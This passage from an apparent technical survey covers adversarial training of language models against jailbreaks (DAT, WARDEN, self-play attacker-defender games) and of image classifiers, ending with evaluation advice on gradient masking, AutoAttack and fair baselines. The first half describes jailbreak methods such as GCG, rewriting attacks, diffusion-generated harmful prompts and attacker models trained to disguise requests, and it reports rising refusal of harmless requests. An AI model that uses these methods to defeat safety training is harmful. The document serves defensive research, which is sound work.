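The last term penalises differences between the trained model's outputs and the original model's on ordinary conversations. The generator supplies data here, as in Rob-GAN, and a gradient search on the embeddings still solves the inner problem. The group set the limit on $\delta$ too high to have any effect, so only the number of search steps (20 for one model and 40 for the other) constrains the attack. This removes a setting to tune, but it also leaves no meaningful perturbation set for a guarantee to cover.

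The theoretical argument compares two averages of the worst-case loss. $R_{\text{pop}}$ draws prompts from the natural distribution $q(x \mid y^-)$, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ draws them from the diffusion model. Suppose the worst-case loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions is at most $\nu$ on average over harmful responses. Then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)| \le 2M\nu$$

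Both averages use the same distribution of harmful responses, so they can differ only through the prompts. For each response, the averages of a function bounded by $M$ under two prompt distributions differ by at most $2M$ times the distance between those distributions. Averaging this bound over responses proves the result.

The bound is informative only if $\nu$ is well below 1, because two numbers between $-M$ and $M$ can't differ by more than $2M$ anyway. As with generated images, nobody can measure the distance $\nu$ well. The log-probabilities in the loss also have no natural bound. Clipping the loss would provide one, but Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs that Xhonneux and colleagues had used, because robustness improved without them. The theorem also doesn't directly describe the training prompts, because they are a selection from the diffusion model's output rather than a plain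 sample of it.

The diffusion model LLaDA-8B generated 1,000 prompts for each behaviour in the training part of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The group ran these prompts on the model they wanted to defend and kept the 16 per behaviour that drew the most harmful responses, for 1,600 prompts in all. They then tested the trained models with five attacks on 100 behaviours from another collection, JailbreakBench. A behaviour counts as broken if any of the five attacks succeeds. The table gives attack success rates for Llama3-8B, and its last column gives the compliance rate on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

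| Training | GCG | Rewriting by another model | Random variations | Repeating the request | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Gradient search alone | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Generated prompts alone | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Both (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

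The two figures of 88% have different causes. After training with the gradient search alone, the model failed on prompts from the diffusion model. After training on generated prompts alone, it resisted most of those but failed when an attacker tried many random variations of a request. Only combining the two fixed both weaknesses. With the best competing method, which mixes attacks on tokens and on embeddings, attacks still succeeded on 77% of behaviours.

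On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, DAT lowered the share of broken behaviours to 18%, compared with 93% for continuous training. Models trained with DAT also refused more harmless requests. On Llama3-8B, compliance on XSTest fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, the same level as with continuous training alone. On Qwen2.5-14B, it fell from 74.8% to 46.4%, eight points below continuous training.

Training on more prompts made the model more resistant to attack, as long as the prompts were effective. Using 16 generated prompts per behaviour instead of one reduced the success rate of the diffusion attack on Llama3-8B from 54% to 22%. A model trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts resisted 39% of diffusion attacks, compared with 78% for one trained on the 16 most effective, at the same level of compliance.

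The main weakness of the evidence is that a diffusion model writes the prompts for both training and the strongest test attack by the same method, although the test behaviours are different. On the other four attacks, the highest success rate against Llama3-8B was 13% after continuous training and 8% after DAT, and against Qwen2.5-14B it was 14% and 5%. These improvements are much smaller than the fall from 88% to 36%. The comparison also leaves out translation and the past tense, the two failures that motivated the method.

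DAT has been tried with only one family of diffusion models, and there is little other work to compare it with. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found only four published papers that use diffusion to attack language models.

### Giving hard examples more weight

A developer can also keep the same prompts and change how much each one counts. WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replaces the plain average of the adversarial losses with the worst weighted average near it. With $P$ for equal weights on all examples and $Q$ for the new weights, the objective is

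$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\, \text{KL}(Q \| P) \le r} \; \mathbb{E}_Q\left[L_{\text{adv}}\right] - \kappa\, \text{KL}(Q \| P)$$

The radius $r$ limits how far the weights can move from equality, and the small penalty $\kappa$ keeps the calculation stable. By convex duality, the inner maximum equals

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \lambda r + T \log \mathbb{E}_P\left[\exp(L_{\text{adv}}/T)\right], \qquad T = \lambda + \kappa$$

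Each example's weight is proportional to $\exp(L_{\text{adv}}/T)$. The same formula gave the best distribution of perturbations for one image, but here it is applied across training examples. A smaller $T$ again puts more weight on the highest losses. WARDEN either learns $\lambda$ with the model or solves for it at every step.

The method leaves the attack unchanged, so it can be added to continuous training or CAPO. The table gives the average success rate over four kinds of attack on 40 behaviours, and the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered.

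| Model and method | Attack success, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO, $\lambda$ solved | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO, $\lambda$ solved | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Llama3-8B, continuous training, $\lambda$ learned | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
| Llama3-8B, continuous training, $\lambda$ solved | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |

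Only the Mistral result is a large gain with little downside. Zephyr-7B became more robust partly by refusing more than half of the harmless requests. The choice of $\lambda$ matters a great deal. On Mistral-7B, a fixed value of 5 gave an attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than CAPO without reweighting. Too large a radius also made the model less robust, probably because a few examples then dominated training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting can't protect against attacks unlike those already in the data, the problem DAT's generated prompts are meant to address.

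### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

On text, the generator that takes over the inner search can be a second language model, the attacker, which rewrites requests. The attacker outputs discrete tokens, so gradients from the defender's loss can't flow back to it as in image training, and researchers train it with reinforcement learning instead. The attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers, a judge model scores the answer, and an update makes the attacker more likely to write high-scoring prompts. The perturbation set becomes every rewrite that, according to a judge, keeps the intent of the original request.

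*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. The defender earns reward for safe answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker earns the exact opposite. The attacker therefore also gains when it makes a harmless request look suspicious enough to refuse, which discourages the defender from refusing everything. Both players get a further reward for following a set format, and the attacker gets another for preserving the original request's intent.

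Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe on every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose an unsafe answer scores −1 and a refusal scores at least 0. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would score −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so this can't be an equilibrium. The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. "Safe" also means only that the judge model counts the answer as safe, and a defender that refuses every request meets the guarantee too.

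The equilibrium can also leave unsafe answers in place when the defender answers at random. Suppose that, for some prompt, 90% of its answers are useful and score 0.5, while the rest are unsafe and score −1. Its expected score is 0.35, so an attacker who can already hold it to 0 on another prompt has no reason to send this one, and the equilibrium does nothing to remove the unsafe answers. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the best possible response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a safe fallback is always available, every answer the defender might give is then safe. Wen and colleagues call the exact equilibrium generally intractable for language models and approximate it by training two separate models in turn. This alternating training can cycle, as it does with image classifiers.

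*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues against making the rewards exact opposites, because an attacker can then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. In the paper's method, AdvGame, the attacker wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it has to disguise one kind of request as the other. The players are separate models, because a model that can write good attacks is unsafe as a defender. The judge compares two answers instead of scoring each alone. The paper shows that a unique equilibrium exists if each player can set every probability independently and is penalized for moving away from its original model. Real networks can't set probabilities independently, so the result doesn't cover them.

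The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. HarmBench and WildJailbreak are fixed sets of adversarial prompts, while the next two attacks adapt to the model. The last column is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Rewriting by another model | GCG | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 45.0% | 61.6% | 100% |
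| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 37.2% | 23.4% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 7.2% | 25.3% | 94.4% |

AdvGame was far more robust to readable attacks but no better against GCG, which was deliberately left out of training and whose prompts are often unreadable. On Llama3.1-8B, the share of harmless prompts the model answered fell much further, from 98.8% to 69.9%.

The design of the judge and the stability of training contributed more to these gains than having an attacker that keeps improving. When Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker only to follow the required format, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. It rose to 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time, and to 49.5% when the current models wrote the training text instead of copies whose weights were running averages.

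Self-RedTeam makes a similar comparison on Qwen2.5-14B. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 74.2% of the time against the original model, 50.5% after reinforcement learning on fixed attacks, and 37.2% after self-play. An attack spread over several conversation turns still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Self-play kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play.

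New attackers can still defeat models trained this way. *DARWIN* (2026) tested the published defenders from MAGIC and another co-training method against an attack that keeps adding to a pool of strategies. The attack succeeded more than 92% of the time against each defender.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, blame two failures that reinforce each other. The attacker settles on a few strategies, and the defender forgets how to resist earlier ones. DACE sorts attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm by 10 styles of attack, which makes 120 cells. With $H$ for the entropy of the stored attacks' distribution over the cells, a new attack earns a bonus of

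$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{H(\text{archive with the new attack}) - H(\text{archive})}{\text{largest increase any cell could give}}\right)$$

An attack in the emptiest cell earns the full bonus of 1, even when the archive is so large that one attack hardly changes the entropy. A reworded version of an old strategy earns little because it stays in the same cell. However, the attacker assigns its own attacks to cells, so it could earn the bonus by mislabelling them. Yu and colleagues try to limit this with supervised training beforehand and an audit afterwards.

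DACE mixes stored attacks into the defender's training to prevent forgetting, as Rusak and colleagues did with earlier noise generators. It estimates the threat from an attack with $s$ successes and $f$ failures as $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. The estimate for a new successful attack starts at 2/3 and falls to 1/2 after one refusal, so a single lucky refusal does not remove the attack. Both counts shrink by a fixed factor each round, because an attack that failed against an earlier defender may work against the current one. Yu and colleagues report broader attacks and better robustness to attacks unlike those in training, with no loss of general ability.

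## Testing a model trained against a generator

A defence can look strong because the attacks used to test it were weak, for images as well as text. Image defences are easier to test because the perturbation set is fixed and an attacker can follow the gradient to the pixels, so researchers have agreed on a standard set of attacks.

Testing a network against a single attack can overstate its robustness, as Dong and colleagues' results for two CIFAR-10 networks show. The first, trained on FGSM, had an accuracy of 79.86% under FGSM but 0.12% under 20-step PGD. The second was trained with feature scattering, which uses perturbations that push a batch's internal features away from those of the clean images. Its accuracy was 70.85% under 20-step PGD, but it classified only 37.40% of test images correctly under every one of the group's six attacks, so PGD alone missed most of its weakness.

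### Six tests in order

The tests below start with the attacker the classifier already knows and move steadily away from it.

1. Attack the test images with the generator from training. Low accuracy means that joint training failed at its own task or that the result doesn't carry over to new images. High accuracy says little, because the classifier may only have learned to neutralise this generator.
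2. Freeze the classifier and train new generators against it from several random starts. If accuracy drops, the old generator was lagging or stuck.
3. Run PGD with at least 100 steps and several restarts. A drop here reveals perturbations that the generators did not find.
4. Run AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. A further drop means that PGD's step size or loss was unsuitable.
5. Run attacks that make no use of the classifier's own gradient. If they succeed where gradient attacks failed, the gradient is misleading.
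6. Count an image as correct only if the classifier got it right under every attack.

The second test can add little on a classifier that already resists PGD. Dong and colleagues trained fresh generators against their finished classifiers. The classifier trained against a noise-fed generator was 52.8% and 52.5% accurate under two fresh generators, and 52.3% accurate under 20-step PGD. By contrast, a fresh attack network greatly reduced the accuracy of Hamm and Mehra's FGSM-trained MNIST classifiers.

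For the third test, the change in accuracy as PGD takes more steps matters as well as the final figure. Going from 20 to 100 steps lowered the accuracy of Dong and colleagues' noise-fed method by one point. The same change lowered the accuracy of Baytaş and Deb's classifier by nine points, so 20 steps were clearly too few to measure its robustness.

In symbols, with $A$ for the set of attacks and $a(x_i)$ for the image that attack $a$ makes from $x_i$, the last test computes

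$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{the classifier labels } a(x_i) \text{ as } y_i\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Averaging over attacks instead would hide the problem, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works. The feature-scattering network's average accuracy over the six attacks is 64.3%. Accuracy under all the attacks together can be lower than under any single attack, because different attacks fool the classifier on different images. For the noise-fed method, accuracy was 51.2% under the strongest single attack and 49.8% under all six together.

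### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a classifier's gradient gives an attacker no useful direction even though damaging perturbations exist. The classifier is no more robust than before, but PGD stops finding its errors.

The simplest cause is overconfidence. Suppose a network gives the correct label a score of 3 and a single wrong label a score of 1. The softmax gives the wrong label a probability of 0.12, and the gradient of the cross-entropy is informative. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change any decision, but it reduces the wrong label's probability to about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD doesn't move.

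Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy. A strong gradient attack on the cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant was enough to make PGD effective, and Croce and Hein's full set of attacks reduced accuracy to 40.2%. A similar effect accounted for most of the apparent robustness of Raina and colleagues' overconfident text classifier.

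Gradient masking is a particular risk for a classifier trained against a generator that receives the input gradient, because training can reward the classifier for making that gradient uninformative.

Jiang and colleagues checked their own classifiers for five published warning signs:

- One-step attacks do more damage than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without gradients do more damage than attacks with them.
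- Random perturbations find errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger limit $\epsilon$ does not make attacks more successful.
- Attacks with no limit still fail on some images.

They found none of these signs. For instance, 100,000 random perturbations per image lowered accuracy only two to three points below its clean level. But their transfer tests used classifiers trained with the slimmer generator, not the ones behind the main results. The CW attack reduced the slim one-step classifier's accuracy to 42.7%, ten points below the 53.0% under 20-step PGD, so PGD on cross-entropy had overstated that network's robustness. The main one-step classifier did not show this gap. Its accuracy was 53.5% under CW and 51.2% under PGD.

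A network can have misleading gradients without showing the first warning sign. The accuracy of a network trained with feature scattering fell as expected when the attacks got stronger, from 77.4% under FGSM to 70.9% under 20 steps of PGD and 68.8% under 100 steps.

### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers would not have to choose any settings. Two of its four attacks are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adapts its step size. APGD starts with steps of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at set iterations. It halves the step and continues from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

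The first version maximises cross-entropy. The second maximises a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. With $z_y$ for the correct label's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores, the basic form of this loss is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For scores of 3, 1 and 0, with the first label correct, this gives $-2/3$. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the value, so overconfidence can't flatten the loss. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong label at a time and tries nine, which covers every wrong label in CIFAR-10.

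The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradient. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks this way. On all but one, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points on 13 networks and more than 30 on eight. They also tested nine randomised classifiers, averaging 20 gradient computations at each step to cancel the randomness. Seven of those lost more than 10 points, which supports the earlier suspicion that weak attacks explain some of the gains from randomising.

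AutoAttack is still the usual standard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. Croce and Hein themselves presented it as a minimum, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, also records the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. The two figures sometimes differ:

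| CIFAR-10 defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | What lowered the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, an operator added to a trained network | 75.3% | 73.1% | APGD with a substitute gradient for the added operator |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.3% | 64.2% | APGD images transferred from the network it was built on |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.5% | 7.4% | 30 restarts of Square Attack, plus APGD |

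The second row shows why the procedure should include transfer attacks. A defence that starts from an existing network may hide the defended model's gradient, but an attacker can still use the original network's gradient, often to find the same weaknesses.

Gradient-free attacks also need enough queries. Dong and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs at many random nearby points. Their noise-fed method kept 62.5% accuracy with 256 points per estimate and 55.7% with 2,048. The lower figure is still above the 52.3% under PGD, as expected if there is no gradient masking, but accuracy fell with each increase in the number of points.

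### Re-tests of published defences

Croce and Hein's re-tests include one network trained against a perturbation generator. Jang and colleagues presented this network in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (2019), and their method appears as L2LDA in Xiong and Hsieh's comparison. The table compares the network's CIFAR-10 results with those of three methods that don't use a generator. One of these, adversarial interpolation, makes an image's internal features resemble those of another image and adjusts its label during training.

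| Training method | Accuracy originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Generator (Jang and colleagues) | 37.4% | 37.8% | 35.0% | 44.3% | 35.0% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 66.9% | 36.5% |

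The generator-trained network lost only 2.5 points, slightly less than the PGD-trained one, and showed no sign of masking. Its accuracy is low partly because it is a small 20-layer network, while the PGD-trained one is much wider. In Xiong and Hsieh's fairer comparison, on a wide network, the method was about one point behind PGD training.

On MNIST, the same method had seemed better than PGD training, with a reported accuracy of 94.6% against 89.6%. AutoAttack lowered these to 88.0% and 88.5%, which erased the lead. Square Attack caused the generator-trained network's drop, since APGD on cross-entropy had left it at 94.1%. Square Attack also lowered accuracy below the reported figure on all nine MNIST networks in the study, so this weakness of gradient attacks isn't specific to training against a generator. Thresholds like those in the first layer of Mądry and colleagues' network are a plausible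 reason, because the gradient is zero wherever a small change in a pixel doesn't cross the threshold.

Feature scattering and interpolation lost 24 and 32 points. A better search on the same loss would not have exposed these drops, because APGD on cross-entropy left accuracies above the reported ones. The black-box Square Attack lowered accuracy more than APGD did, which was a sign of the problem, and changing the loss showed its full extent. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, compares white-box and black-box attacks as one of its checks before a full evaluation.

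Jiang and colleagues reported their highest figures for a version of adversarial interpolation that uses a trained generator. The reported accuracy was 80.9% under 20-step PGD and 73.5% under 100-step CW, compared with 75.3% and 61.7% for plain interpolation. Neither attack targets each wrong label in turn, as the attack that exposed plain interpolation in the re-test did. The re-test did not include the generator version, so its true accuracy is unknown. A figure of 80% is very unlikely, because it would exceed the best result on RobustBench, which came from a far larger network trained on millions of extra images.

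### The baseline matters as much as the attack

Jiang and colleagues' main result has a different problem, which is that it is compared with the quoted PGD baseline mentioned earlier. Dong and colleagues later trained the same type of wide residual network with PGD, using early stopping and a better weight decay, and tested it in nearly the same way.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD |
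|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, as quoted by Jiang and colleagues | 87.3% | 47.0% | not given |
| Two-step generator, Jiang and colleagues | 85.4% | 54.3% | 52.1% |
| PGD, retuned by Dong and colleagues | 86.4% | 54.5% | 54.2% |
| Generator of means and standard deviations, same settings as retuned PGD | 87.3% | 54.9% | 54.6% |

The retuned PGD network matches or beats the two-step generator in every column, so the generator's seven-point lead came from a weak baseline. Its remaining advantage is its shorter training time. Dong and colleagues' paper gives three accuracies for PGD training under 20-step PGD: 45.9% for the network that Mądry and colleagues published, 50.0% for the group's own first version, and 54.5% after retuning. This range is wider than most of the improvements that papers on generators report.

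Their retrained version of Jiang and colleagues' method is also evidence against a large advantage from training with a generator. It reached 48.6% under 20-step PGD, compared with 50.0% for PGD training, although their settings may not have suited the generator.

A fair comparison keeps four things equal:

Architecture can affect robust accuracy more than the training method does. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, a RobustBench entry, used 100 million synthetic images to train three networks. The smallest reached 58.5% robust accuracy, a wide one 63.4% and the largest 66.1%.

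A fair comparison also requires the same training data. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* trained the same large architecture with and without extra images, and reached 65.9% robust accuracy with them and 57.1% without.

The stopping rule can create or remove a method's lead. In Robey and colleagues' results, BETA was 4.6 points ahead of PGD training at the last checkpoint but only 0.7 points ahead at the best one. The checkpoint should be chosen using held-out images. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that robust accuracy swings noticeably between epochs, so picking the highest peak on the test images overstates the result.

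The compute for adversarial training with a generator includes the generator's passes, its updates and any training done beforehand. The earlier comparison between FGSM-SDI and two-step PGD is a good example to follow because the two methods took about the same time. Tuning also takes compute, and researchers usually tune a new method more than its baseline.

Some recent tests include these conditions. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which measures how well AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, includes an adversarial training task. The system may change only the inner attack and the outer loss, while the data, architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and test attacks stay fixed. Pan used a similar shared protocol, training every method for 100 epochs and choosing the checkpoint with ten-step PGD on validation images. His guarded one-step method reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack,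 and only a multi-step PGD method did better. On his networks, FAB and Square Attack found no errors that APGD had missed.

### The best results so far

RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark of this kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). To enter, a classifier must generally have non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop when it classifies an image, according to a copy of RobustBench's documentation at Ecosyste.ms. A classifier trained against a generator can meet all three conditions because the developer discards the generator after training.

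As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 result on the leaderboard is 73.7% robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255, with 93.7% accuracy on clean images. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. MeanSparse has a higher AutoAttack score but, as shown above, a lower accuracy under the best known attack. Salvatore and colleagues point out that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

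All of the top ten entries either trained on synthetic images or build on a network that did. Generators are therefore central to the best results as a source of data, but the leading methods still use a short PGD-style search to find perturbations during training.

LAS-AT is the highest-ranked entry with a learned attacker, in 43rd place with 57.6%. Its attacker network chooses the settings of a PGD search for each image, so PGD still produces the perturbation. The same classifier architecture reached 57.1% with an ordinary search and no extra data, and 70.7% when Wang, Pang and colleagues trained it with 50 million synthetic images. These networks also differ in other training details, but the results suggest that more data has helped far more than a learned attack. Jang and colleagues' network, which did train on a generator's perturbations, ranks 90th of 99.

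### A checklist

1. State the perturbation set, the architecture, the training data and the clean accuracy. Include the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture, which *VanillaBench* notes that RobustBench does not provide.
2. Choose the checkpoint on held-out images with a multi-step attack, and use the same rule for every method.
3. Report accuracy under the training generator, but never as the main result.
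4. Train several fresh generators on the frozen classifier and keep the strongest.
5. Increase PGD's steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.
6. Run all of AutoAttack on the full test set and report each attack separately, so that readers can see whether Square Attack beats the gradient attacks.
7. Transfer attacks from a separately trained copy, and from any network that the classifier was built on.
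8. Raise $\epsilon$ until accuracy reaches zero. If it never does, the attack is failing.
9. If any check suggests masking, change the attack's loss, aim at each wrong label in turn and design an attack for this particular defence.
10. Report the share of images that survive every attack.
11. Retrain the PGD baseline with the same architecture, data and compute, and tune it as carefully as the new method.
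12. Publish the classifier's weights and the training code, so that others can repeat the tests with stronger attacks.
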